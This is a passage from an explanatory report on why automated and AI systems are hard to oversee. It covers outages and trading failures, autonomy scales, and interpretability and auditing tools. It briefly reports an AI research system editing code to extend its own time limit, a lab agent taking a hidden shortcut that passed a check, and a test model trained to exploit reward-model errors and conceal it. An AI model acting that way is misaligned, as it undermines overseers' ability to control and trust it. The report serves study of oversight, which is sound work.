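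*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) explains that a failure is "normal" when the system's design already allows it, and that designers who had foreseen it would probably have changed the design. Such a failure need not be frequent.

Perrow's theory covers some opacity as well as complexity, because it includes interactions that operators cannot see. At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel went out when the controls signalled a relief valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. An indicator of the valve's actual position would have given the operators the fact they were missing.

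Perrow also thought that the two properties make contradictory demands on management, because interactive complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires immediate, rehearsed responses under central command.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, disputed this after studying "high-reliability organisations", which run hazardous technology with few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Despite the navy's strict hierarchy, even the lowest-ranking person on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately on seeing a danger. Crews also trained constantly and passed on what they learned. On this view, a well-run organisation can combine central command with local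 initiative, so accidents are not inevitable.

Leveson, whose four conditions for control appear above, and three co-authors criticised both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They thought Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is and can often reduce both. They also thought the Berkeley researchers had drawn their lessons from systems that were less tightly coupled than they looked. Air traffic control, for example, keeps aircraft far enough apart that one problem does not immediately cause another. And they accused both sides of confusing reliability with safety. A system can fail even when every part does what its designers specified, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander.

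The dispute is hard to settle because there is no agreed measure of interactive complexity or coupling. A researcher who already knows that a system had an accident can easily find both in it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly requires anyone who applies Perrow's theory to AI to identify the interactions that matter in the particular deployment. Few organisations publish enough detail for that, but Amazon did after a large failure in 2025.

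### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, one of its main databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours and affected thousands of websites and apps. The software involved was conventional automation, not a trained model, and AWS engineers could read the code of every component.

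AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how the disruption began. Computers find DynamoDB by looking up its addresses in the domain name system (DNS). These addresses belong to load balancers, machines that spread incoming requests across many servers. AWS constantly adds and removes load balancers, so it automated the DNS updates with two components. A planner monitors the load balancers and regularly issues a new plan, which lists the ones to use and how much traffic each should get. An enactor then writes the plan into DNS. AWS ran three enactors independently, in separate locations, so that updates would continue if one failed.

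Each enactor checked once, before it started writing, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. After finishing, it deleted plans much older than its own. Both steps are reasonable. The table below shows how they combined to cause the failure. The order of events comes from AWS, and the plan numbers are invented.

| Moment | Delayed enactor | Fast enactor | Plan in use for DynamoDB's main address |
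|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 101 is newer than plan 100, and starts work | Has not started | 100 |
| 2 | Is still retrying its updates to other addresses | Writes plan 150 everywhere | 150 |
| 3 | Reaches the main address and writes plan 101 | Starts deleting old plans | 101 |
| 4 | Has no further part in the failure | Deletes plan 101 | None |

The delayed enactor's check was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the enactor used it. At 11:48 pm Pacific time, deleting plan 101 removed every address for DynamoDB in the region at once. It also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no enactor could apply a new plan, so the automation could not repair the error.

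Engineers traced the problem to the address records by 12:38 am, 50 minutes after it began. They restored all the records by 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40 as their computers discarded copies of the empty record. If DynamoDB had been the only service affected, the outage would have lasted less than three hours.

But other AWS services depended on DynamoDB, including the system that manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. That system holds a lease on each server and renews it every few minutes through a check that needed DynamoDB. Virtual machines that were already running were unaffected, but the leases gradually expired, and AWS cannot start a new virtual machine on a server without a lease.

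When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew all the expired leases. There were so many that the attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system at 4:14 am, and the leases were back by 5:28.

New virtual machines could then start, but they lacked working network connections because the system that distributes network settings had a backlog of its own. The service that checks whether load balancers are healthy was testing machines whose settings had not yet arrived, so it kept removing healthy equipment from use and then putting it back. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic safety response that removed more capacity. Engineers switched off that response at 9:36 am. Virtual machines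 were back to normal at 1:50 pm, and AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 pm, although it was still repairing some customers' data warehouses early the next morning.

A smaller failure in the same outage shows how an interaction between systems can make a precaution ineffective. AWS had designed its customer support site to move to another region in an emergency, and it did. AWS had also designed the site to ignore an account database if it failed to respond. During the outage the database did respond, but with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

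Perrow's theory fits the later stages of the outage well, but it fits the original fault less well. It would have been very hard to predict that an out-of-date address plan would lead, hours later, to the removal of healthy load balancers. But programmers have long known that a check can go out of date before the program acts on it, and they have standard ways to prevent this, such as repeating the check at the moment of writing. Gergely argues in *What caused the large AWS outage?*, a newsletter article for software engineers, that it should have been easy to foresee one enactor getting far ahead of another. The engineers also found the source of the trouble within an hour, so they were not baffled for long. Most of the delay came from getting the other services working again.

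The fault depended on the order in which the enactors acted, so reading each component separately would still have been a poor way to find it. If three enactors each take ten steps, the thirty steps can occur in about 5.6 trillion orders. One good rule can make every order safe, so a programmer does not need to check them all, but they first have to suspect that the order matters.

Gergely points out that AWS did not explain why one enactor was so slow, or why the clean-up could delete records that were in use. These gaps are a problem of opacity for anyone outside the company who wants to judge whether the fault is likely to recur.

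### Whether a person approving each plan would have caught the fault

Suppose AWS had required an engineer to approve every plan as the planner issued it. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that plan 101 or plan 150 was faulty. Each was a suitable list of load balancers at the time, so the engineer would have rightly approved both.

Asking an engineer to approve the plan's deletion just before it happened would not have been much better. A request to delete a plan many versions out of date looks like routine cleanup. The engineer would have refused it only if the request had also shown that the plan was in use. A designer who had thought to display that fact could equally have programmed the enactor never to delete a plan in use, which would have worked at any hour without an engineer.

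An engineer could have caught the mistake when the delayed enactor was about to replace plan 150 with plan 101, if both numbers were on the screen. But a computer can compare two numbers more reliably. DynamoDB also has hundreds of thousands of address records that need frequent updates, so an engineer who had to approve all the changes would soon have stopped reading them carefully.

Approval might have prevented the outage in a different way, by delaying the plans. If the engineer had released each plan only after all three enactors had finished with the previous one, no enactor could have fallen far behind the others, whatever the engineer thought of the plans. But approval between an enactor's check and its first change would have given the check more time to go out of date.

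AWS's repairs mostly changed the design. It switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it fixed the fault and added protection against incorrect plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can lose when health checks fail, slow incoming work when a queue gets long, and test how the server-management system recovers. The limits on capacity loss and incoming work loosen the coupling between services, which supports Leveson's view that engineers can reduce it. But AWS made these changes only after the accident showed where they were needed, which is roughly what Perrow would have expected.

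### Interaction among AI agents

Companies have begun to divide work among several AI agents, which interact in ways that tests of a single agent cannot reveal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that agents that are each safe on their own may be unsafe as a group, even when one organisation controls all of them. For example, agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes miscoordination, such as a misunderstood handover, from errors or false beliefs that spread between agents. Miscoordination resembles Perrow's interactive complexity, and tight coupling helps errors spread.

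An overseer with complete logs may still be unable to follow what such a group is doing. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, suggest that agents can gradually change the meaning of terms as they paraphrase one another's messages, which can lead the overseer to misread the logs. The researchers had not yet tested their account experimentally.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, ran experiments with simulated offices staffed by AI agents. In one, five agents with different customer service roles could each compensate a customer up to a limit, and the company capped the customer's total compensation. The agents could look up earlier payments, but across ten AI models, their combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although an agent could stay within its own limit every time. An overseer who checked the payments one at a time would have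 found nothing wrong.

Another experiment tested whether information stayed accurate as it was passed along. In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that they were personally inclined to support an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. An agent's summary left out that qualification, the customer database then listed the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount had been approved. In 38 of the 150 runs, the final email was wrong about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Anyone could have read all of these documents, but they could have found the error only by comparing the email with the original meeting.

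These failure rates do not show how often real offices will have such problems, because Ma and colleagues built the scenarios to make particular failures possible. The interactions were also much simpler than those in the AWS outage. An overseer who knows that the total matters only has to add up the payments to detect a broken cap.

Simple interactions of this kind are often easy to repair once found. Ma and colleagues used AI agents to diagnose the failures and change the workflows, for instance by making an agent carry the permissions of the person it acts for. In 100 new runs across five scenarios, all with one AI model, the original failures occurred only 3 times. However, new audits of the repaired workflows produced 30 findings about problems the researchers had not set out to fix.

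## Autonomy: when the system acts before anyone can intervene

The pneumonia models only gave advice, so a doctor could always ignore them. The software behind the AWS outage acted without human approval, and it had removed all of DynamoDB's addresses before any engineer could investigate. When a system chooses and carries out its own actions, an overseer who can see and understand everything may still be too late to intervene.

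Autonomy has at least four parts, and a system can have a lot of one and very little of another. People often overlook this when they call one system more autonomous than another.

### Four parts of autonomy

Discretion over means is how far a system decides for itself how to reach its goal. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes a range that runs from a fixed procedure, to a procedure with adjustable settings, to a planner that searches through possibilities its engineers defined, to an agent that works out a course of action as it goes. An overseer can inspect a fixed procedure before it runs, but an agent's course of action does not exist until the agent has a goal, so the overseer can only test the agent and try to predict what it will do.

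One way to measure a system's autonomy is to count the actions it takes between human checks. Elapsed time is a rougher measure, because the same model can run at different speeds.

Reach is the set of things the system can change, such as files, bank accounts or machines. A list of its permissions gives a first estimate, but some systems try to extend their own limits, and a limit gives little protection if the system can rewrite it. Passi and Singh describe an example from Sakana AI's tests of The AI Scientist, a system for automating research that the company introduced in 2024. The testers had limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments exceeded the limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend it instead of making the experiments faster.

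Reversibility is whether anyone can undo an action, and how quickly. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment if it finds out in time, as Manheim and Homewood point out in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025), but nobody can unsend an email to a customer. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), emergency off switches and rollbacks may not work for agents whose actions are consequential and irreversible.

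A car's fuel injection system acts too fast for anyone to supervise it live, but it has almost no discretion and affects only one engine. Manheim and Homewood note that engineers control such systems by setting strict limits in advance, which works if they can specify every situation where the limits must hold. An AI agent that books a non-refundable holiday has far more discretion, but only one of its actions matters, so a person can check that action beforehand.

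### The ten-level scale

Automation turned people from operators of machines into supervisors, as Liu and Xu recount in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). Engineers wanted a way to describe how far this had gone. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, published a ten-level scale. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a widely used version in 2000, which runs roughly as follows.

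| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
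| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

The change between levels 5 and 6 of the scale is important because, if the person is distracted, nothing happens at level 5 but the action goes ahead at level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer reports afterwards, which is a matter of opacity. Moving a system from level 9 to level 7 would help people find out what it had done but wouldn't give them any more power to prevent it.

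Parasuraman and colleagues also thought that one rating per system was too crude. They rated automation separately for gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, so a system could score high for analysis and low for action. But the four ratings don't measure how much a system can affect, whether its actions can be reversed, or how many actions it takes between checks. A program that deletes temporary files and a program that trades shares could both be at level 10 on all four.

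Critics of levels of autonomy point to people losing track of the situation, changing circumstances and problems of trust. Manheim and Homewood explain these criticisms by arguing that the levels almost always treat control as a single loop with a person either inside or outside it. The levels therefore focus on who decides and who acts, whereas the problems critics have found mostly come from people failing to make sense of the situation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a similar complaint about newer schemes that classify the user's role. When a user moves from doing the work to approving it, the label "approver" does not show that anyone could do the new job. The job requires judging each decision as an expert would, following a plan over many steps, and remembering what the agent has already done.

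A level also cannot be assigned to a model alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how the user supervises it. The same coding agent is at about level 5 when it asks permission for every command, and at level 7 or above once the user has turned those requests off.

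### From goal to plan to execution

According to Passi and Singh, users who give an agent a goal delegate both action (the work) and discretion (the judgment about how to do it). The agent turns the goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and errors can enter at either stage. Passi and Singh call the resulting difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap".

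One example comes from a study of a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there gave an agent data on how fruit flies moved while a small light went on and off, and asked it to compare the flies' speed in the two conditions. They expected it to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. Instead, the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin of error. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

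Nobody had to catch this error quickly, because it happened in a test task and the records were still there afterwards. If the agent's next step had been to delete the original recordings, the same review would have come too late. To catch such an error live, a user has to follow the agent's work while the plan is still changing, but Mitchell and colleagues say agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them.

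Users can narrow the gap in advance by giving more detailed instructions, which leave the agent less room for wrong assumptions. The laboratory's researchers debated how much of the method to specify, because detailed instructions risked doing the scientifically important part of the work for the agent.

### The time condition

An overseer can prevent harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time to harm

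The time to harm runs from when the system begins to go wrong until the damage is serious and can no longer be undone.

This extends a security rule that Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, gives as *P* > *D* + *R*, where *P* is how long a protective device holds off an attacker, *D* is the time to detect the attack and *R* is the time to respond. In Schwartau's example, a jewellery shop detects a robbery in one second and the police arrive two minutes later, so the window would have to hold for more than 121 seconds. Those two minutes include 20 seconds for the police to analyse the call. Working out what is wrong with an AI system can take far longer, so that step needs its own term in the rule.

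| Property | Main effect on the time condition |
|---|---|
| Opacity | Lengthens the time to notice, perhaps without limit |
| Complexity | Lengthens the time to understand |
| Autonomy | Shortens the time to harm |

Each part of autonomy affects the condition differently. If a system takes more actions between checks, more damage can build up before anyone looks. Greater reach makes each action more dangerous and can lengthen the time to act, because there are more places to stop the system. An irreversible action brings the deadline forward to the moment the system takes it. Discretion mostly lengthens the time to understand, because the overseer cannot look up what the system was supposed to do next.

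Suppose a fault takes an overseer 5 minutes to notice, 20 to understand and 5 to act on, and causes serious harm after 60. The overseer has 30 minutes to spare. If the system becomes ten times faster, the harm arrives after 6 minutes. A perfect display would cut the time to notice the fault to zero, but understanding it and acting on it would still take 25 minutes. With a perfect explanation but no such display, the response would still take 10 minutes. With both, it would take 5 minutes, and the overseer would prevent the harm with one minute to spare.

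Designers can also lengthen the time to harm. They can cap what the system does in a given period, keep its actions reversible for longer, or make it wait for approval, so that the time to harm starts only once someone approves. These measures can help even if nobody understands the system any better. For irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation beforehand and, where technically feasible, providing a way to undo them. The software would trace which planned actions depend on the one awaiting confirmation and continue with the rest.

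The condition is simplest when there is a single deadline, but in many failures the damage builds up steadily.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares in about 45 minutes. The best account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

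Knight's order router divided each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. Its servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally used a counter to detect when it had filled a customer's order. Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

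In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on the old Power Peg code. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no way to detect when to stop.

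The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It eventually lost about $460 million on these positions. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) gives the firm's own figure of $461.1 million. The loss averages roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran, although Knight did not realise it minute by minute.

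Knight should have had enough time to notice the fault. From about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up as soon as the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits on each account, gave no automatic warnings, and became inaccurate when trading was heavy.

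Staff took much longer to understand the problem. The account in which the shares appeared also collected positions from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where these shares came from. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Removing a recent update is a sensible first response to trouble, but here it spread the fault from one server to all eight, because flagged orders were still arriving and the flag started Power Peg on any server with the old code.

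Anyone at Knight with access to the servers could have read the code on them. But to avoid the mistaken repair, the engineers had to realise that the old and new code used the same flag for different purposes. This was partly a problem of complexity and partly one of opacity, since nobody had told them that the eighth server was different. One message telling them this might have saved the firm, which makes the unread emails especially unfortunate. More time would also have helped the engineers, though it would not have helped the doctors with the pneumonia network.

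The loss cannbe split between speed and wrong diagnosis because each multiplied the effect of the other. If losses had built up evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $51 million. If the router had made only one trade a second, it would have made 2,700 trades in the 45 minutes the engineers took and lost about $310,000. These figures are rough, partly because Knight's own trades moved prices. The SEC also did not give a time for the failed repair, so there is no way to tell how much it added to the loss.

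Speed made the loss ruinous, and it continued while the engineers looked for the cause. They could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do so, and the SEC concluded that it should have. Disconnecting would have disrupted customers' trading, so an engineer acting alone would not obviously have chosen it. Kitchen Soap (2013), an engineering blog, quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's argument that listing what people should have done does not explain why they acted as they did. That argument is fair to the engineers, but it does not excuse Knight, which could have set a rule beforehand.

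Knight could also have had a computer stop the orders. It had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted positions, but had not linked it to any control that could do this. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic cut-off might have worked almost at once, without needing any information about Power Peg. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

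Foster classes automated trading systems as carrying out fixed policies because people define their strategies in advance. Knight's router had very little discretion, but it was dangerous because it took millions of unchecked actions, could reach the whole stock market, and made trades that Knight could not simply take back.

### The DAO, June 2016

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a public computer network with its own currency, ether. In spring 2016 investors put in ether worth about $150 million, planning to decide together how to spend it. Anyone could read the program, but nobody had the authority to halt it. To move the money to a corrected version, investors would have needed to hold a vote, with at least two weeks for debate.

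An investor who disagreed with the others could split off and take their share into a new fund with the same rules. The program paid the departing investor before it updated its record of what they owned. On 17 June an attacker used software that requested another split after each payment, while the record still showed the full share. The program was acting on out-of-date information, much like the delayed enactor at AWS. By repeating these requests, the attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, around a third of the fund, into a new fund.

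This happened even though the code was public. Programmers had openly discussed this type of flaw earlier in the month, and one of The DAO's creators had assured investors that it put none of their money at risk.

The attacker could not spend the ether immediately. The rules kept it in the new fund for 27 days, and withdrawing it after that required a proposal with a further waiting period. People noticed the theft on the first day, so they had several weeks to respond. Some of them used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. Ethereum's developers proposed an update to freeze the stolen ether, but dropped it when researchers found that it would expose the network to a different attack. On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of the network adopted another update, which transferred the ether to a program that let investors get their money back.

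The first repair was wrong at both Knight and The DAO. Knight's engineers discovered the mistake through its effects on live trading, while Ethereum's developers had time to find the problem, abandon the plan and try another. The delay at The DAO postponed the harm without making the code easier to understand or giving anyone control over the fund.

The recovery was also partly luck, because the 27-day delay was meant to give other investors time to join a split, not to stop thieves. The delay helped only because people could change the network the fund ran on. Some users thought nobody should have changed it, and they kept the original version running as Ethereum Classic.

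### How long people let AI agents run

AI agents have much more discretion than Knight's router and The DAO, which both followed fixed rules. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic measured how much freedom people give its coding agent, Claude Code. The study divides the agent's work into turns, each of which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

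The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so greater model ability was probably not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it bigger tasks.

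Experienced users supervised the agent differently from new ones.

| Measure | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let every action run without approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since a user who has already refused a bad action has less reason to interrupt, but the evidence is indirect. People who use the agent hundreds of times may have differed from other users from the start, and they may attempt harder tasks. Only about a third of interruptions gave Claude missing technical context or corrected it, and 17% happened because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also do not show whether users interrupted in time.

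The study examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Human involvement was therefore lower on the tasks an overseer would probably need longest to understand. Both percentages are upper estimates, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

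Anthropic's newer study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and measures discretion and the number of actions more directly. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People who knew the subject well prompted about 12 actions per instruction, compared with 5 for novices.

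The February study classified 0.8% of the actions it examined as irreversible, but the risk grows with the number of actions between checks. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be about 8% in a chain of 10 and about 55% in a chain of 100. Real chains will differ, because irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work and the 0.8% comes from many products besides Claude Code. Most irreversible actions are harmless, but an overseer who checks only at the end of a long chain may find that some of it cannot be undone.

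Later figures on approval may be hard to compare with those from February, because in May 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" available to more Claude Code subscribers. In this mode, routine actions run without the user's approval, while automatic safety checks block actions that look destructive or suspicious.

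## What making a system transparent does and does not repair

Showing overseers how a system works is the natural remedy for opacity, and it was enough for the doctors who explained the asthma rule. But it gives overseers more to look at and does not slow the system down. Researchers have tested how much transparency helps with models that fit on one screen and with large language models whose workings they can only partly read.

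### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Most had the help of a simple model that added $350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot and a constant. A longer version kept those values and added six more features, such as the number of bedrooms and the distance from the subway.

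The first experiment divided 1,250 people at random into five groups.

| Group | People | What they saw of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | 248 | Its predictions and both weights |
| Clear, eight features | 247 | Its predictions and all eight weights |
| Black box, two features | 247 | Its predictions and which two features it used |
| Black box, eight features | 256 | Its predictions and the fact that it used all eight features |
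| No model | 252 | Nothing |

Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment. The researchers rounded the predictions and, with one exception, chose apartments on which the two versions of the model agreed. For those apartments, the four groups that had a model differed only in how it was presented.

After ten practice apartments, each person worked through twelve more. People with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual: a one-bedroom with two bathrooms, and an invented one-bedroom with three. Neither version of the model used the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so both priced these apartments far too high. The two extra bathrooms in the invented one added $700,000 to its predicted price.

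People who saw inside the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though on ordinary apartments people would on average have done better by copying the model. On the three-bathroom apartment, seeing inside did harm, because people with a clear model stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people with a black box did. On the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how close they stayed to the model's prediction.

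Three more experiments checked this result and looked for the reason.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people with a clear model correct its worst mistakes less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices at a tenth of the New York level, to match typical US homes | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model | No significant difference |
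| 4, without a warning | 397 | Two-feature model only, and nobody had to guess its predictions | Yes |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | The same, but a message pointed out the unusual apartments | No significant difference |

The fourth experiment included a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and should be taken into account. Both numbers were already on the screen, yet the warning improved people's estimates and nearly closed the gap between the clear model and the black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues concluded that the details of the model had probably distracted people from the apartment. They had also considered whether people who correctly guessed the model's inflated prediction then stuck too closely to their own guess. This may have contributed in the first two experiments, but it cannot explain the gap in the fourth, where nobody guessed the model's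 prediction.

The design separates opacity from complexity by varying them independently. Showing people the model's weights removes opacity about the model, and raising the number of features from two to eight makes it more complex. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main results, although the result was the same in both experiments.

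The failure to correct the worst mistakes is harder to classify, but it looks more like a lapse of attention, which Sterz and colleagues would count under self-control. Opacity cannot be the cause, because the people who did worse had more information. Complexity also seems an unlikely cause, because a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is not hard to recognise as odd, and the number of features in the model seemed to make little difference.

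All the participants were lay people paid a flat fee, and they used one linear model in one property market. Professionals who worked with the same model every day might learn to ignore the weights until they needed them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the details until the user asks for them, flagging unusual cases automatically, and having users make their own estimate first. The third and fourth experiments provide some support for the last two ideas.

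The same study contains a good argument for transparency. The researchers needed test apartments that the model would misprice, and they found its weakness by reading the weights, which clearly put too high a value on extra bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. The weights distracted people who were pricing one apartment after another, but they were very useful to people who had time and were looking for a fault.

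In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) argue that transparency is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a model, because somebody still has to reason about what transparency reveals. A large decision tree is transparent but too big to take in as a whole. An overseer who asks about a single case can follow one path and ignore the rest. This is rarely possible with neural networks, because they process all their inputs together.

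### Reading a language model's internal activity

A large language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the model produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, that holds the results of the calculation so far. Anyone who runs the model can record its activations, but the numbers have no labels showing what they represent.

Interpretability tools are meant to supply the labels. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. Someone then has to work out what each feature stands for by looking at the texts that trigger it most strongly. One feature might respond to chocolate in recipes. The Jacobian lens reads out concepts that the model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe how to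 improve it. To test such readings, researchers can "steer" the model by adding numbers to an activation to strengthen or weaken a concept, then check whether the output changes as expected.

Another tool gives its readings in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy to describe an activation in words, and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can mark the descriptions directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that a description counts as good if the second copy can use it to rebuild the activation accurately. The score is:

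fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the system does no better than always guessing the mean, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The system scored about 0.3 to 0.4 before the main training and 0.6 to 0.8 after it. Even the best version therefore loses about a fifth of the variation, and the lost part may be important.

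The descriptions do capture something that affects the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it". The description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. They edited the description to mention a mouse instead, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

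The tool also helped find a real fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt contained any plausible hint of it. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples.

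But the descriptions contain many false statements. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, included a reference to a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are right more often than details, and a statement that recurs across several tokens is more likely to be true. Researchers can check statements about the text by reading it, but statements about the model's calculations are harder to check.

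A plausible explanation is weak evidence by itself. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent responses because it did not correct for the number of tests. Several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can similarly produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The rabbit and the Russian answers are better evidence because the researchers confirmed them by other means.

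### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

An auditor does not know in advance what is wrong. Marks and colleagues (2025) created a test case by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective. Companies often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores the answers. The test model learned to exploit the reward model's errors and to hide that it was doing so.

The version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited was based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its early training data included documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, like a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, like an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Later training taught the model to act on 47 of them. An auditor who notices that the model adds chocolate to recipes has found only a symptom,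 and succeeds only by discovering that the model has learned about these biases and is exploiting them.

Earlier successes at this task depended on access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent attempt the task many times with different tools.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the natural language autoencoder | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
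| None | The agent could find the root cause | No reliable help |
| Early training data only | No benefit, because searching already worked well | No reliable help |
| All the training data | The agent succeeded more often | No reliable help |

Agents that could search all the data did worse than agents that could search only the early part. Those with full access seemed to expect the fault to come from later training, so they searched mostly the later data and missed the invented study. As with the apartments, extra information drew attention away from what mattered.

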